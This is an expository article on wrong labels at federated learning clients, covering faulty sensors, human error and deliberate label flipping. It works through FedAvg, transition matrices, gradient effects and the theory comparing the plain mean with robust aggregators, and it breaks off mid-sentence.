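# Wrong labels at federated learning clients: faulty sensors, human error, deliberate label flipping and their effect on the shared model

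## Federated training and the three sources of wrong labels

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without bringing the data together. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into one shared model, the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the text they type are good training data but often too private or too large to upload. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google now trains features of its Gboard phone keyboard this way, and that Apple and Meta have built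 their own production systems.

Most of these models learn from labelled examples. A label is the answer that goes with a training input, such as "dog" for a photograph or the next word for a half-typed sentence. Some of these labels are wrong, and in ordinary training an engineer can check the dataset for them. In federated learning, nobody outside the client can see the data, and the errors affect the global model through the client's updates. The harm depends a good deal on where the errors came from, how many clients share them and what one measures.

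### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own examples.
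4. The server collects the results and combines them, often leaving out clients that are too slow.
5. The server changes the global model accordingly, and the next round begins.

The standard rule for combining the results is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. Call the global model at round *t* $w_t$. A selected client *k* starts from $w_t$, splits its examples into small batches and, for each batch *b*, takes one step $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$. Here ℓ measures how badly the model's predictions miss the client's labels and η is the step size. After one or more passes over its data the client holds a model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average over the set $S_t$ of selected clients:

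$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n_t}\,w_{t+1}^{k},\qquad n_t=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples at client *k*. (The 2016 pseudocode writes the sum over all clients, although only a sample of them trains in each round.)

Suppose three hospitals take part with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, giving them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights depend only on how many labels each hospital has, not on their accuracy, so if the largest hospital labels carelessly, its model still makes up 60% of the average.

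The server cannot check the labels because it never receives them, and on phones there is often no annotator to ask. McMahan and colleagues wanted tasks whose labels come from ordinary use, such as the next word a user types or the user's choice to share or delete a photo. The server does receive model updates, but they are a poor substitute for the data, since a client with flipped labels can send an update of ordinary size, according to *AntiFLipper* (2025), a paper on defending against such clients. Many systems also hide individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum over all clients in the round. Google has used it with thousands of clients per round, for Gboard language models among others, according to Daly and colleagues.

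One partial workaround, mentioned by Avent and colleagues, is to train a generative model with federated learning, adding noise to protect individuals, and inspect the synthetic examples it produces. This may expose a gross fault such as inverted pixels, but it is much less likely to expose a few hundred dog images labelled "cat".

### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

The term "federated learning" covers two quite different kinds of system. In cross-device systems, the clients are phones, wearables or other small devices, each with little data. In cross-silo systems, they are organisations such as hospitals and banks. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes cross-silo systems as having two to a hundred clients, all expected to take part throughout.

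For training on phones, Avent and colleagues give order-of-magnitude ranges of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A phone will probably take part in training a given model at most once. Organisations have fixed identities and can take part in every round.

A client with bad labels can affect the shared model more when there are fewer clients. If a million phones hold equal amounts of data and a thousand of them take part in each of a thousand rounds, each phone takes part once on average and supplies a thousandth of that round's average. If the clients are ten hospitals with equal amounts of data, each supplies a tenth of every round's average. Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but have enormous influence among organisations. However, organisations can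 employ someone to clean their data before training starts.

Clients also hold different data. The data are even, or IID (independent and identically distributed), if each client's examples amount to a random draw from one common pool. Real clients' data are seldom IID. One person photographs cats and another food, and a children's hospital sees different diseases from a cancer centre. Such data are heterogeneous, or non-IID.

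Experimenters usually start from a public image collection and divide it unevenly among the clients. They commonly use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), each client draws its own mix of classes, and a parameter α sets how alike the mixes are. The mixes become identical as α grows without limit, and each client holds a single class as α approaches zero. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that draws a new set of proportions for each class and divides that class among the clients accordingly. With five clients, a draw of 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03 sends 52% of the pictures in a class to client 2 and 3% to client 5. This variant gives clients different amounts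 of data as well as different mixes, so two papers with the same α need not have the same kind of split.

The same survey roughly classes α of 0.1 or less as extreme, values around 0.5 as moderate, and 100 or more as close to even. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a fixed α mostly changes class proportions and leaves out other irregularities of real clients, such as a long tail of very small datasets and clients that come and go. Results on such splits therefore tend to look better and steadier than results on natural splits, such as those where each client holds one person's handwriting.

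Clients' data can be heterogeneous and still be correctly labeled. A client whose photographs are nearly all of cats may have perfect labels, but its update can lie as far from the average as the update of a client that labels dogs as cats. A rule that discards unusual updates may therefore exclude people whose data is unusual but correctly labeled.

### Sensor faults

Studies that try to find which client caused a wrong prediction give faulty sensors, human error and deliberate label flipping as possible causes. Of the three, faulty sensors are the least directly connected to labels.

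A sensor that fails outright stops sending data, which someone may notice. Faults are harder to spot when the sensor keeps running. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, lists the usual ones: isolated outliers, spikes, a value that stays stuck, unusually high noise, and slow drift. Miscalibration also causes wrong readings. The survey *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) describes it in terms of gain, offset and drift. If the true value is *x*, a faulty sensor may record $r = gx + o + \varepsilon$, where the gain *g* should be 1, the offset *o* should be 0, and ε is random noise. Bias loosely means a wrong gain, a wrong offset or both, and drift means that they change over time. For electrochemical sensors, the survey cites a data sheet that puts the drift in gain at no more than 5% a year.

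A sensor fault usually spoils the input but not the label. For example, a client phone with a scratched lens may take a blurred picture of a dog, which its owner still correctly tags "dog".

A sensor error becomes a label error if the sensor also produces the label, as in glucose forecasting. People with diabetes wear a sensor that measures glucose continuously, and a model predicts their future level. The training target is the sensor's own later reading, for instance after 30 minutes in *Multi-Continental Healthcare Modelling Using Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2024), where the clients are hospitals. In *FedGlu* (Dave, Vyas and colleagues, 2024), each of the 125 patients is a client. The model takes two hours of readings (24 values) and predicts a later one. Readings below 70 mg/dL count as hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose, and readings above 180 mg/dL count as hyperglycaemia,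 or high glucose.

A single fault can affect many sensors of this type. In November 2025 the manufacturer Abbott (2025) announced a correction covering about three million glucose sensors in the United States because some could give falsely low readings, a fault it traced to one production line. The announcement concerns treatment decisions, not model training, and Dave and colleagues used other makers' devices. But if a client's sensor read 20 mg/dL too low, a true value of 80 would enter the training data as 60, and a normal glucose level would be labelled as hypoglycaemia.

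The damage is subtler than that from a random wrong label, though, because the 24 input readings come from the same sensor and are also too low, so the client's data remain consistent in the sensor's own units. The error matters when a fixed threshold turns the reading into an event, or when the fault begins after the input readings but before the target. In *FedGlu*, it would also matter more during fine-tuning. The clients train the global model on plain squared error, but each patient then fine-tunes it with a loss that adds a penalty for targets outside the 70–180 range, such as a false 60.

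A fault can also attach a correct label to the wrong input. *Studying Accuracy of Machine Learning Models Trained on Lab Lifting Data* (2023) describes workers who wore motion sensors while a camera recorded them for labelling. The motion sensor's clock drifted away from the camera's, and predictions came out up to several seconds late. Even if the labeller marked the start of each lift correctly in the video, the label ended up on the wrong stretch of movement. With one-second windows the model partly absorbed the offset, but with shorter windows the problem was much worse. In some trials the back sensor was also misplaced, which corrupts the input but does not shift the labels.

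### Human error

People mislabel data when two classes look alike or when a trainee reads scans that a specialist should have read. *FedRG* (2026) also lists crowdsourcing and weak supervision, in which rough automatic rules replace a careful annotator, as sources of wrong labels. Phone users can mislabel data by accidentally tapping "not relevant" if the app treats that tap as a label.

People often misreport when they fell asleep and when they woke up, so wrong sleep labels should cluster around those times. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) uses ExtraSensory, a collection of about 300,000 minutes of phone and watch measurements from 60 people who reported their own activities. The paper's noise estimate does rise around falling asleep and waking. Nobody has the true sleep times to check the estimate against, which is a recurring difficulty with real human errors.

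Differences in site conventions are harder to call errors. One hospital may code a borderline shadow as disease while another codes it as normal. Each follows its own rules consistently, so more staff training would not help. One hospital's labels become wrong only when someone evaluates the shared model against the other's rules.

In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that each site labels its own data and nobody cross-checks it, so sites differ in the kinds of honest errors they make as well as in how often they make them. For example, one site might repeatedly label dogs as "cat", while another mislabels examples from many classes.

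### Deliberate flipping

In a label-flipping attack, a malicious client changes the labels of its own training examples but not the inputs, then trains normally. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish targeted flipping, which swaps specific labels, from untargeted flipping, which shuffles labels at random. Attackers use targeted flipping to make the model confuse one particular class with another, and untargeted flipping to make it worse overall.

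*Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) gives a typical experimental example of targeted flipping. A fifth of the clients are malicious from the first round and relabel class 1 (the source class) as class 0 (the target class). In other runs, 30% of the clients are unreliable but not malicious. Their labels change to a random other class in 50% or 80% of cases, or their inputs receive heavy random noise, which crudely approximates a faulty sensor.

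In model poisoning, unlike label flipping, the attacker alters the update itself and can send numbers that no honest training would produce. In a trigger-based backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small visual mark, to training inputs so that the model errs when the pattern appears. Label flipping needs no such pattern and causes errors on ordinary inputs.

A flipped label doesn't show whether the error was deliberate. If a careless clinic and a saboteur mislabel the same dogs as cats, they hold identical datasets and will send the same update, apart from the randomness of training. But an attacker who controls several clients can make them all flip labels in the same way, while honest clients tend to err in different directions. In the simulated CIFAR-10 data (small photographs in ten classes) of Peng and colleagues, 9 of 20 clients change all the flipped labels of a class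 to a single wrong class. Across all 20 clients combined, however, the most common wrong class receives only 33% of a class's flipped labels on average. That spread is partly due to the simulation, which draws each client's error pattern independently. Real people share some confusions, and Peng and colleagues note that human annotation errors recur across clients.

### The transition matrix

A transition matrix records a client's labelling habits. For each true class *c* it gives the probability of each recorded label *j*:

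$$T_k(j\mid c)=P(\text{recorded label}=j \mid \text{true class}=c,\ \text{client}=k).$$

Take three classes in the order cat, dog, bird, with true classes as rows and recorded labels as columns. Every row adds up to 1, and a perfect client has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three imperfect clients might look like this:

$$T_{\text{pair}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4&0\\0&0.6&0.4\\0.4&0&0.6\end{pmatrix}\quad
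T_{\text{sym}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}\quad
T_{\text{site}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand matrix shows a pair flip, in which all the wrong labels for a class go to one other class. The middle matrix shows symmetric noise, in which the wrong labels are spread equally over all the other classes. Both of these clients have 40% of their labels wrong. The right-hand matrix shows a client whose only error is labeling 30% of its dogs "cat". A targeted attack produces the same pattern, often with every dog labeled "cat".

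The number of wrong labels at a client depends on its mix of classes as well as on the matrix. If the site that labels 30% of its dogs "cat" has 900 dogs and 100 cats, 270 of its 370 "cat" labels, or 73%, are wrong. If it has 100 dogs and 900 cats, 30 of its 930 "cat" labels, about 3%, are wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore pair the matrix with the client's class proportions and call the two together its labelling signature.

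In a label-flipping attack, the relabelled share is the fraction of all source-class training examples, across all clients, that carry the wrong label. If dog examples are spread evenly across clients and a fifth of the clients relabel all of theirs, the relabelled share is 20%. If the split is very uneven, that fifth might hold hardly any of the dog examples or nearly all of them. Knowing that 20% of clients were malicious is therefore not enough to work out how many labels they flipped.

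A matrix of this kind assumes that, at a given client, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Misreported sleep violates this assumption because a minute of sleep at three in the morning is much less likely to be mislabeled than a minute just before waking. A trainee's labels also violate it if the trainee gets the easy scans right and the hard ones wrong. Simulations that draw wrong labels from a matrix spread the mistakes over all examples of a class, whereas real mistakes would be concentrated on the difficult ones.

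### Measuring the damage

Overall accuracy, the percentage of test examples that the global model classifies correctly, measures the effect of untargeted label flipping reasonably well, but it can be badly misleading for a targeted attack.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the images in each class of a test set with ten classes of 1,000 images. If an attack stops the model from recognising any dogs but leaves the other nine classes unaffected, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. The drop could never exceed ten points, because dogs make up a tenth of the test set. If the model still recognised half the dogs it used to, accuracy would fall by 4.5 points, which a reader could easily attribute to an unlucky training run.

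Two other measures use only the test examples from the source class. Source-class recall is the percentage of them that the global model still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the percentage that it classifies as the target class. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* defines the rate the same way for its flip from class 1 to class 0. If the model classifies 700 of the 1,000 dogs as cats, 100 correctly and the rest as other classes, recall is 10% and the attack success rate is 70%. If a clean model would also classify 60 of the dogs as cats, the baseline is 6% and the attack accounts for 64 of the 70 percentage points. Reporting the success rate without this baseline overstates the attack's effect.

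Rare classes make overall accuracy even less informative. According to Dave and colleagues, typically 2–10% of glucose readings fall in the hypoglycaemic range. A classifier that missed every one of them could be right 90–98% of the time but would never give the warning that patients most need.

All of these measures require a test set with correct labels. Laboratory studies have one because the experimenters corrupted the training labels themselves and kept the originals. A working federation may have to evaluate the model on its clients' own data, where some labels are wrong. *AntiFLipper* notes that at a client with flipped labels, a prediction that matches the original label counts as a mistake. A model that resisted the attack would therefore score lower at that client than one that learned the flipped labels.

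## What theory says about wrong labels in an averaged model

A client's wrong labels affect the global model through gradients. A gradient measures how fast the loss would increase with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient for a classifier's last layer is simple enough to work out by hand.

### How one flipped label moves the weights

The earlier layers of a network turn a photograph into a list of numbers, its features *h*. The output layer holds a list of weights $\theta_c$ for each class *c*. It combines these with the features into a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

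$$p_c=\frac{\exp(\theta_c\cdot h)}{\sum_j\exp(\theta_j\cdot h)}.$$

The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Let $y_c$ be 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all the others, which is called a one-hot label. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_c}=(p_c-y_c)\,h,$$

so a training step adds $\eta\,(y_c-p_c)\,h$ to the weights of class *c*.

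Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the model already leans towards the right answer. The last two columns give the step for each class as a multiple of $\eta h$:

| Class | Predicted probability | Step if the label is "dog" | Step if the label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Dog | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Bird | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With the correct label, dog, the dog weights move towards the features of this photograph and the cat weights move away from them. Flipping the label to cat reverses both directions. The flip raises the cat step by exactly 1 and lowers the dog step by exactly 1, whatever the model predicted, and does not change the bird step.

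A flipped label also changes the weights more as the model improves. Once the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, a correct label moves the dog weights by only 0.01 times the features, while a flipped one moves them by 0.99 times the features. The total step across all classes can never be longer than √2 times $\eta h$, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Much of the later argument about averaging depends on this limit.

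Two papers on defences use the same formula to decide where a server should look for an attack. *FL-Defender* (2022) derives that flipping labels directly alters the weights and biases of the source and target classes. It adds that the last layer usually has many other classes on which attackers and honest clients agree, which makes the attack harder to spot. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) therefore compares clients only on the gradients for the source and target classes, where it expects the angle between an honest client's gradients and an attacker's to be widest.

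Now take many dog photographs with much the same features and let a share *r* of them carry the label "cat". The correct labels push the dog weights up by $1-p$ each, where *p* is the predicted probability of "dog", and the flipped labels push them down by *p* each. The average push is

$$(1-r)(1-p)-r\,p=1-r-p,$$

which reaches zero at $p=1-r$. With a fifth of the labels flipped, training settles at a model that is 80% sure of "dog". It has lost some confidence but still gives the right answer.

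### When the wrong label wins

The same reasoning carries over to many clients if averaging their models amounts to training on all their data at once. In one case it does so exactly. Let every client take part and take a single step on its whole dataset. Client *k* then sends $w_t-\eta\nabla F_k(w_t)$, where $F_k$ is the average loss over its own examples, and the server computes

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\nabla F_k(w_t)=w_t-\eta\nabla F(w_t),$$

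where *n* is the number of examples at all clients and *F* is the average loss over them. That is the step an ordinary program would take on the pooled data. It doesn't matter which client holds a wrong label, only how many there are.

For inputs that the model cannot tell apart, the pooled loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each label equals its share of the recorded labels, so the model answers with the most common label. If attackers relabel dogs as cats, "dog" remains the most common label until they have relabelled more than half of the dogs. An experiment on sketch recognition fits this prediction. If the data were spread evenly and a fifth of the clients flipped all their dog labels, the model's answers on clear photographs of dogs would not change.

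Honest clients' mistakes add to the attackers' false labels. If honest clients label 30% of their dogs "cat", attackers who hold 29% of all the dogs can get most dogs labelled "cat" by mislabelling all of theirs, since 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.30 = 0.503.

Wrong labels do far less harm when they are spread across many classes. Under symmetric noise with ten classes, an error rate $e$ leaves the true label with a share of $1-e$ and gives each wrong label $e/9$. These shares are equal at $e=0.9$, so the true label stays the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. At an error rate of 80%, it has 20% of the labels, and each wrong label has 8.9%. Most real patterns of error lie between the pair flip and symmetric noise. In the simulated CIFAR-10 federation described earlier, the most common wrong class receives about a third of a class's wrong labels once the clients are combined. The true label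 would then stop being the most common at an error rate of roughly 75%.

Both thresholds apply to unambiguous pictures. Suppose a fraction π of the photographs that look like a particular blurry one show dogs and the rest show cats. If a share r of the dog pictures is relabelled "cat", the share labelled "dog" is $\pi(1-r)$, and the model predicts "dog" only if this exceeds one half. This requires π to be above 0.625 when r is 20%, and above 0.83 when r is 40%. Recall of the source class can therefore fall well before r reaches one half, starting with the most ambiguous pictures.

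### Where the majority argument fails

The majority-voting argument assumes that the model cannot treat a mislabelled dog differently from the correctly labelled dogs around it. A large network can, because it has enough parameters to memorise each training label separately, and experiments have shown that this happens. In the extreme case, a model gives each test picture the label of the most similar training picture. With 20% of dogs relabelled at random, it would get about 20% of dogs wrong, while majority voting would get none wrong. With 40% symmetric noise, it would get about 40% of all pictures wrong. Real networks fall somewhere between majority voting and full memorisation, and tend to move towards memorisation as training goes on.

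When clients hold different kinds of data, the model learns the majority label for each kind of input separately. If a single client holds all the huskies in the federation and labels them "cat", the mislabelled share may be only 20% of all dogs, but it is 100% of huskies, and the model will learn that huskies are cats. In the most uneven split, each class is held by a single client, so a client that flips its labels removes every correct label for its class.

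**Local drift.** In FedAvg each client usually takes many steps before it sends anything, so its model moves towards the optimum for its own data. The average of several optima need not be the optimum for the pooled data. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" for a typical dog. Four careless clients label 80% of their dogs correctly, so their best value is ln 4, or 1.39. A fifth client of the same size labels 999 of its 1,000 dogs "cat", which gives −6.91. If all five train to their own optimum in every round, the server's average is

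$$\frac{4\times1.39-6.91}{5}\approx-0.27,$$

and the model calls the dog a cat, although 64% of all the dogs carry the right label. A client with extremely consistent wrong labels can outweigh several with moderately good ones. One step per round would avoid this, at the price of many more rounds.

**Client sampling.** The server often trains with only some of the clients in each round. Take 50 clients with equal amounts of data, 5 of which have bad labels, and let the server draw 5 at random. The chance that it draws none of the bad ones is

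$$\frac{\binom{45}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}}=\frac{1{,}221{,}759}{2{,}118{,}760}\approx0.577,$$

so about 42% of rounds contain at least one. The full distribution is uneven:

| Bad clients among the 5 drawn | Share of rounds | Their weight in that round's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 40% |
| 3 or more | 0.5% | 60% or more |

Bad clients still have an average weight of 10% over many rounds, as in the pooled data. But about one round in 200 has a majority of bad clients, and if such a round comes near the end, few clean rounds follow to undo its effect. This is barely a problem with large samples. If a thousand phones are drawn from a huge population in which 10% have bad labels, the share of bad clients in a round is usually between 8% and 12%.

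### Robust aggregators

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates. Three such rules recur in the theory, and an example with one parameter shows how they work. If five clients send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0 for that parameter, the plain mean is 1.84.

*Trimmed mean* sorts the values of each parameter, discards the *f* smallest and the *f* largest, and averages the rest. With *f* = 1 it drops 0.9 and 5.0 and returns 1.1.

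*Centred clipping* measures each update's distance from a reference point, shortens any distance above a limit τ to τ, and averages the resulting updates. With a reference point of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the update of 5.0 counts as 1.5 and the average is 1.14.

*FABA* averages the updates and discards the one farthest from the average. It does this once for each client presumed to be bad. Here it discards 5.0 and returns 1.05.

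All three handle extreme values well, but they may not change an ordinary-sized update from a client with flipped labels. *AntiFLipper* notes this about centred clipping.

On very uneven data, these rules also discard updates the model needs. Suppose each of ten clients holds images of one handwritten digit, and consider a pixel that is lit only in images of a 3. At the start of training, when every class has a probability of 0.1, the client with the 3s sends an update that raises the weight connecting this pixel to the class "3" by 0.9 (times the step size and the pixel's brightness). The pixel is never lit in the other nine clients' images, so they send zero for this weight. The plain mean is 0.09, so the model begins to learn. Trimmed mean with *f* = 1 discards the 0.9 as an extreme value and returns zero, in this round and every later one.

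### The case for the plain mean

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) formalise this weakness in a theorem in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. In their set-up, a fraction δ of the clients may have any proportion of their labels wrong, but they otherwise follow the training procedure. The goal is to minimise *f*, the average loss of the honest clients. In each round, every client sends one gradient, smoothed over past rounds by momentum (a running average), and the server combines these gradients.

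Two quantities carry the argument. Bounded heterogeneity means that no honest client's gradient is ever farther than ξ from the gradient of *f*. Bounded disturbance means that no poisoned client's gradient is ever farther than *A* from it:

$$\max_{k\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla f_k(w)-\nabla f(w)\|\le\xi,\qquad \max_{k\ \text{poisoned}}\|\nabla\tilde f_k(w)-\nabla f(w)\|\le A.$$

The proofs also require a smooth loss with a lower limit, and a limit on the random noise in each client's gradients.

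For the plain mean, most of the result fits in one line. If the poisoned clients' average gradient is $\tilde g$, the server receives $(1-\delta)\nabla f+\delta\tilde g$. That differs from the gradient it wants by $\delta(\tilde g-\nabla f)$, whose length is at most δA. A robust aggregator comes with a different guarantee. Its output lies within ρ times the largest honest deviation of the honest average, so its error is at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and on δ. After long training, the average squared gradient of *f* is therefore of order

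$$\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the mean}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust aggregator.}$$

*A* is finite because a flipped label's push is bounded. For softmax regression, an output layer with no network before it, Peng, Li and colleagues show that with *K* classes and non-negative features, neither *A* nor ξ exceeds 2√*K* times the length of the longest average feature vector at any client. If each honest client holds a different class, ξ is also at least a fixed fraction of that length, so *A* and ξ have the same order of magnitude. When data is spread evenly across clients, the honest clients nearly agree, so ξ is close to zero and *A* can be many times larger.

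No rule can remove the error entirely. Suppose nine clients report the number 0 and one reports 1, and the server has to estimate the average over the honest clients. That average is 0 if the client reporting 1 is poisoned, and 1/9 if that client is honest and one of the others is poisoned. The ten reports are identical in both cases, so any rule that does not know who is honest gives the same output and is off by at least 1/18 in one of them. The paper uses this kind of argument to prove a lower bound of order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$.

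When *A* and ξ are of the same order, the theorems give the following rates. The last two columns put in 10% and 30% poisoned clients and leave out all constants:

| Rule | Error, in units of ξ² | δ = 10% | δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1−2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1−3δ)² | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ² | 0.010 | 0.090 |

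At 10%, the figures for the mean, trimmed mean and FABA are within a factor of two of each other. At 30%, FABA is close to the one-third limit above which its guarantee no longer holds, and its figure is a hundred times that of the mean.

The hidden constants can change the ranking. The paper's lemmas give ρ as 2δ/(1−3δ) for FABA, √(24δ) for centred clipping, and 3δ/(1−2δ) times a factor that can reach the square root of the number of honest clients for trimmed mean. With one poisoned client in ten, ρ² is 0.08 for FABA, 2.4 for centred clipping and about 1.3 for trimmed mean, which puts FABA well ahead of trimmed mean. The mean's bound also depends on *A*, and at 10% it is better than FABA's only while *A* is less than about 2.9 times ξ. All these bounds are upper limits on the error, and a rule may do much better than its limit.

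A small gradient also guarantees little about accuracy on any particular class. With ten classes and 10% poisoned clients, the general limit on *A* allows a squared gradient of about 0.4, measured in squared feature lengths. A model that classified every dog as a cat and everything else correctly would have a squared gradient of only about 0.02, because dogs are a tenth of the data, so the theorem cannot rule that model out. The theorem is much better suited to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones.

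### What happened with ten clients

Peng, Li and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of them poisoned. They trained softmax regression and small two-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The poisoned client changed each label *b* either to 9 − *b*, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8, or to the class to which the current global model assigned the lowest probability. They tested the three rules above and LFighter, which clusters the clients' output-layer gradients and discards the smaller and denser cluster.

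Which method did best depended on how the data were split among clients. With softmax regression on evenly spread data, the mean was visibly worse than all the robust rules. With a mild Dirichlet split (α = 1), FABA and LFighter did best. When each client held one class, every method lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least. The neural networks showed the same order on the one-class split, where trimmed mean failed altogether. On evenly spread data, nearly all the methods performed almost as well with the neural networks as training without an attack. Measured values of ξ grew as the split became more uneven, and in the one-class case they were close to *A*, as the theory requires. With two or three poisoned clients, all the methods did worse, and the mean still generally led on the one-class split.

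The one-class split is an odd test of robustness, though, because the poisoned client has the only examples of its digit. The training data then contains no correct labels for that digit, so the server could not teach the model that class even if it knew which client was poisoned. The comparison mainly shows how well each rule preserves accuracy on the other nine digits.

A larger grid of runs with the two-layer network on MNIST is more informative. It crosses six Dirichlet splits with six probabilities that the poisoned client flips a given label. These are the accuracies, in percent, for three of the splits with none and all of the poisoned client's labels flipped:

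| Split (α) | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

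The choice of rule hardly matters when the data are nearly even. At α = 0.1, where the data are still very uneven, the mean scores 11 points below LFighter when every label is flipped, a large gap. At α = 0.01 the mean beats the robust rules, but trimmed mean loses 14 points there even when no labels are wrong, and FABA and LFighter lose 8. These losses come from differences among honest clients' data, and the attack adds to them.

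Over the whole grid, the mean has the best accuracy in 15 of the 30 combinations with flipped labels. These are at the uneven splits and the lower flipping rates.

The mean's own results also seem to fit the majority argument fairly well. Up to a flipping probability of 60%, its accuracy stays within about one point of its clean value on all six splits. With every label flipped, it drops by 9 to 11 points on the four most uneven splits and by less than half a point on the other two. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so the larger drops suggest that the poisoned client held most of the examples of roughly one digit.

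### The case for Byzantine-robust rules

In the same year, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) reached what seems like the opposite conclusion. It proves that a rule built to protect against Byzantine clients, which can send any update at all, also achieves the best possible order of error against clients that only have bad data. Many researchers had suspected that such protection was excessive for these clients.

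The proof has two halves. If *f* of *n* clients have poisoned data and *f* is less than half of *n*, no algorithm can guarantee a loss closer to the honest clients' minimum than order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

Here ζ² is the average squared distance of the honest clients' gradients from their mean, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The argument again uses two indistinguishable federations. The other half shows that trimmed mean, applied to gradients that the clients have smoothed with momentum, reaches an error of the same order even when the *f* clients are Byzantine.

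Here too, limits of the same order can be far apart. With one bad client in ten, the constants in the two theorems give an upper limit of about 3.8 ζ²/μ and a lower limit of about 0.03 ζ²/μ, so the upper is more than a hundred times the lower.

The two papers do not contradict each other, because they let the poisoned clients do different things:

| | Peng, Li and colleagues | Farhadkhani and colleagues |
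|---|---|---|
| What a poisoned client can change | Labels only | Its whole dataset |
| Distance of its gradient from the honest one | At most *A* | No limit |
| Loss function | Smooth | Smooth, and satisfying the PL inequality |
| Heterogeneity | ξ, the largest honest deviation | ζ², the average squared honest deviation |
| Error | Squared gradient | Loss above the minimum |
| Rule that attains the best order | Plain mean, if the data are uneven enough | Trimmed mean with momentum |

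Whether the plain mean or trimmed mean works better depends mostly on how far a client can shift the average. If ten clients estimate an average and one enters a value of a million, the plain mean is off by about 100,000, while trimmed mean ignores the entry. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that trimmed mean is optimal against an attacker who can invent arbitrary inputs, and such an attacker would defeat the plain mean. A client that can only mislabel its images is weaker, and against it the plain mean can match or beat trimmed mean.

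Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, the squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the gap between the loss and its minimum, so the loss is close to its minimum wherever the gradient is small. The paper uses this to bound the loss itself, but neural networks need not satisfy the inequality. Peng, Li and colleagues do not assume it, and their guarantee covers only the gradient.

One error grows with δ² and the other with δ because the two bounds use different measures of heterogeneity. In the hardest cases, a fraction of about δ of the honest clients lie at distance ξ from the rest, so the average squared deviation ζ² is roughly δξ². Substituting this into δζ² gives δ²ξ², so the two lower bounds match in these cases.

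Both papers also assume that every client takes part in every round and sends a single gradient, so their theorems don't cover the local drift and client sampling described above. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks.

Their paper does treat one further case that is closer to honest mistakes, in which every client has some bad examples. If *b* of each client's *m* examples are corrupt, in addition to the *f* wholly corrupt clients, the best possible error is of order

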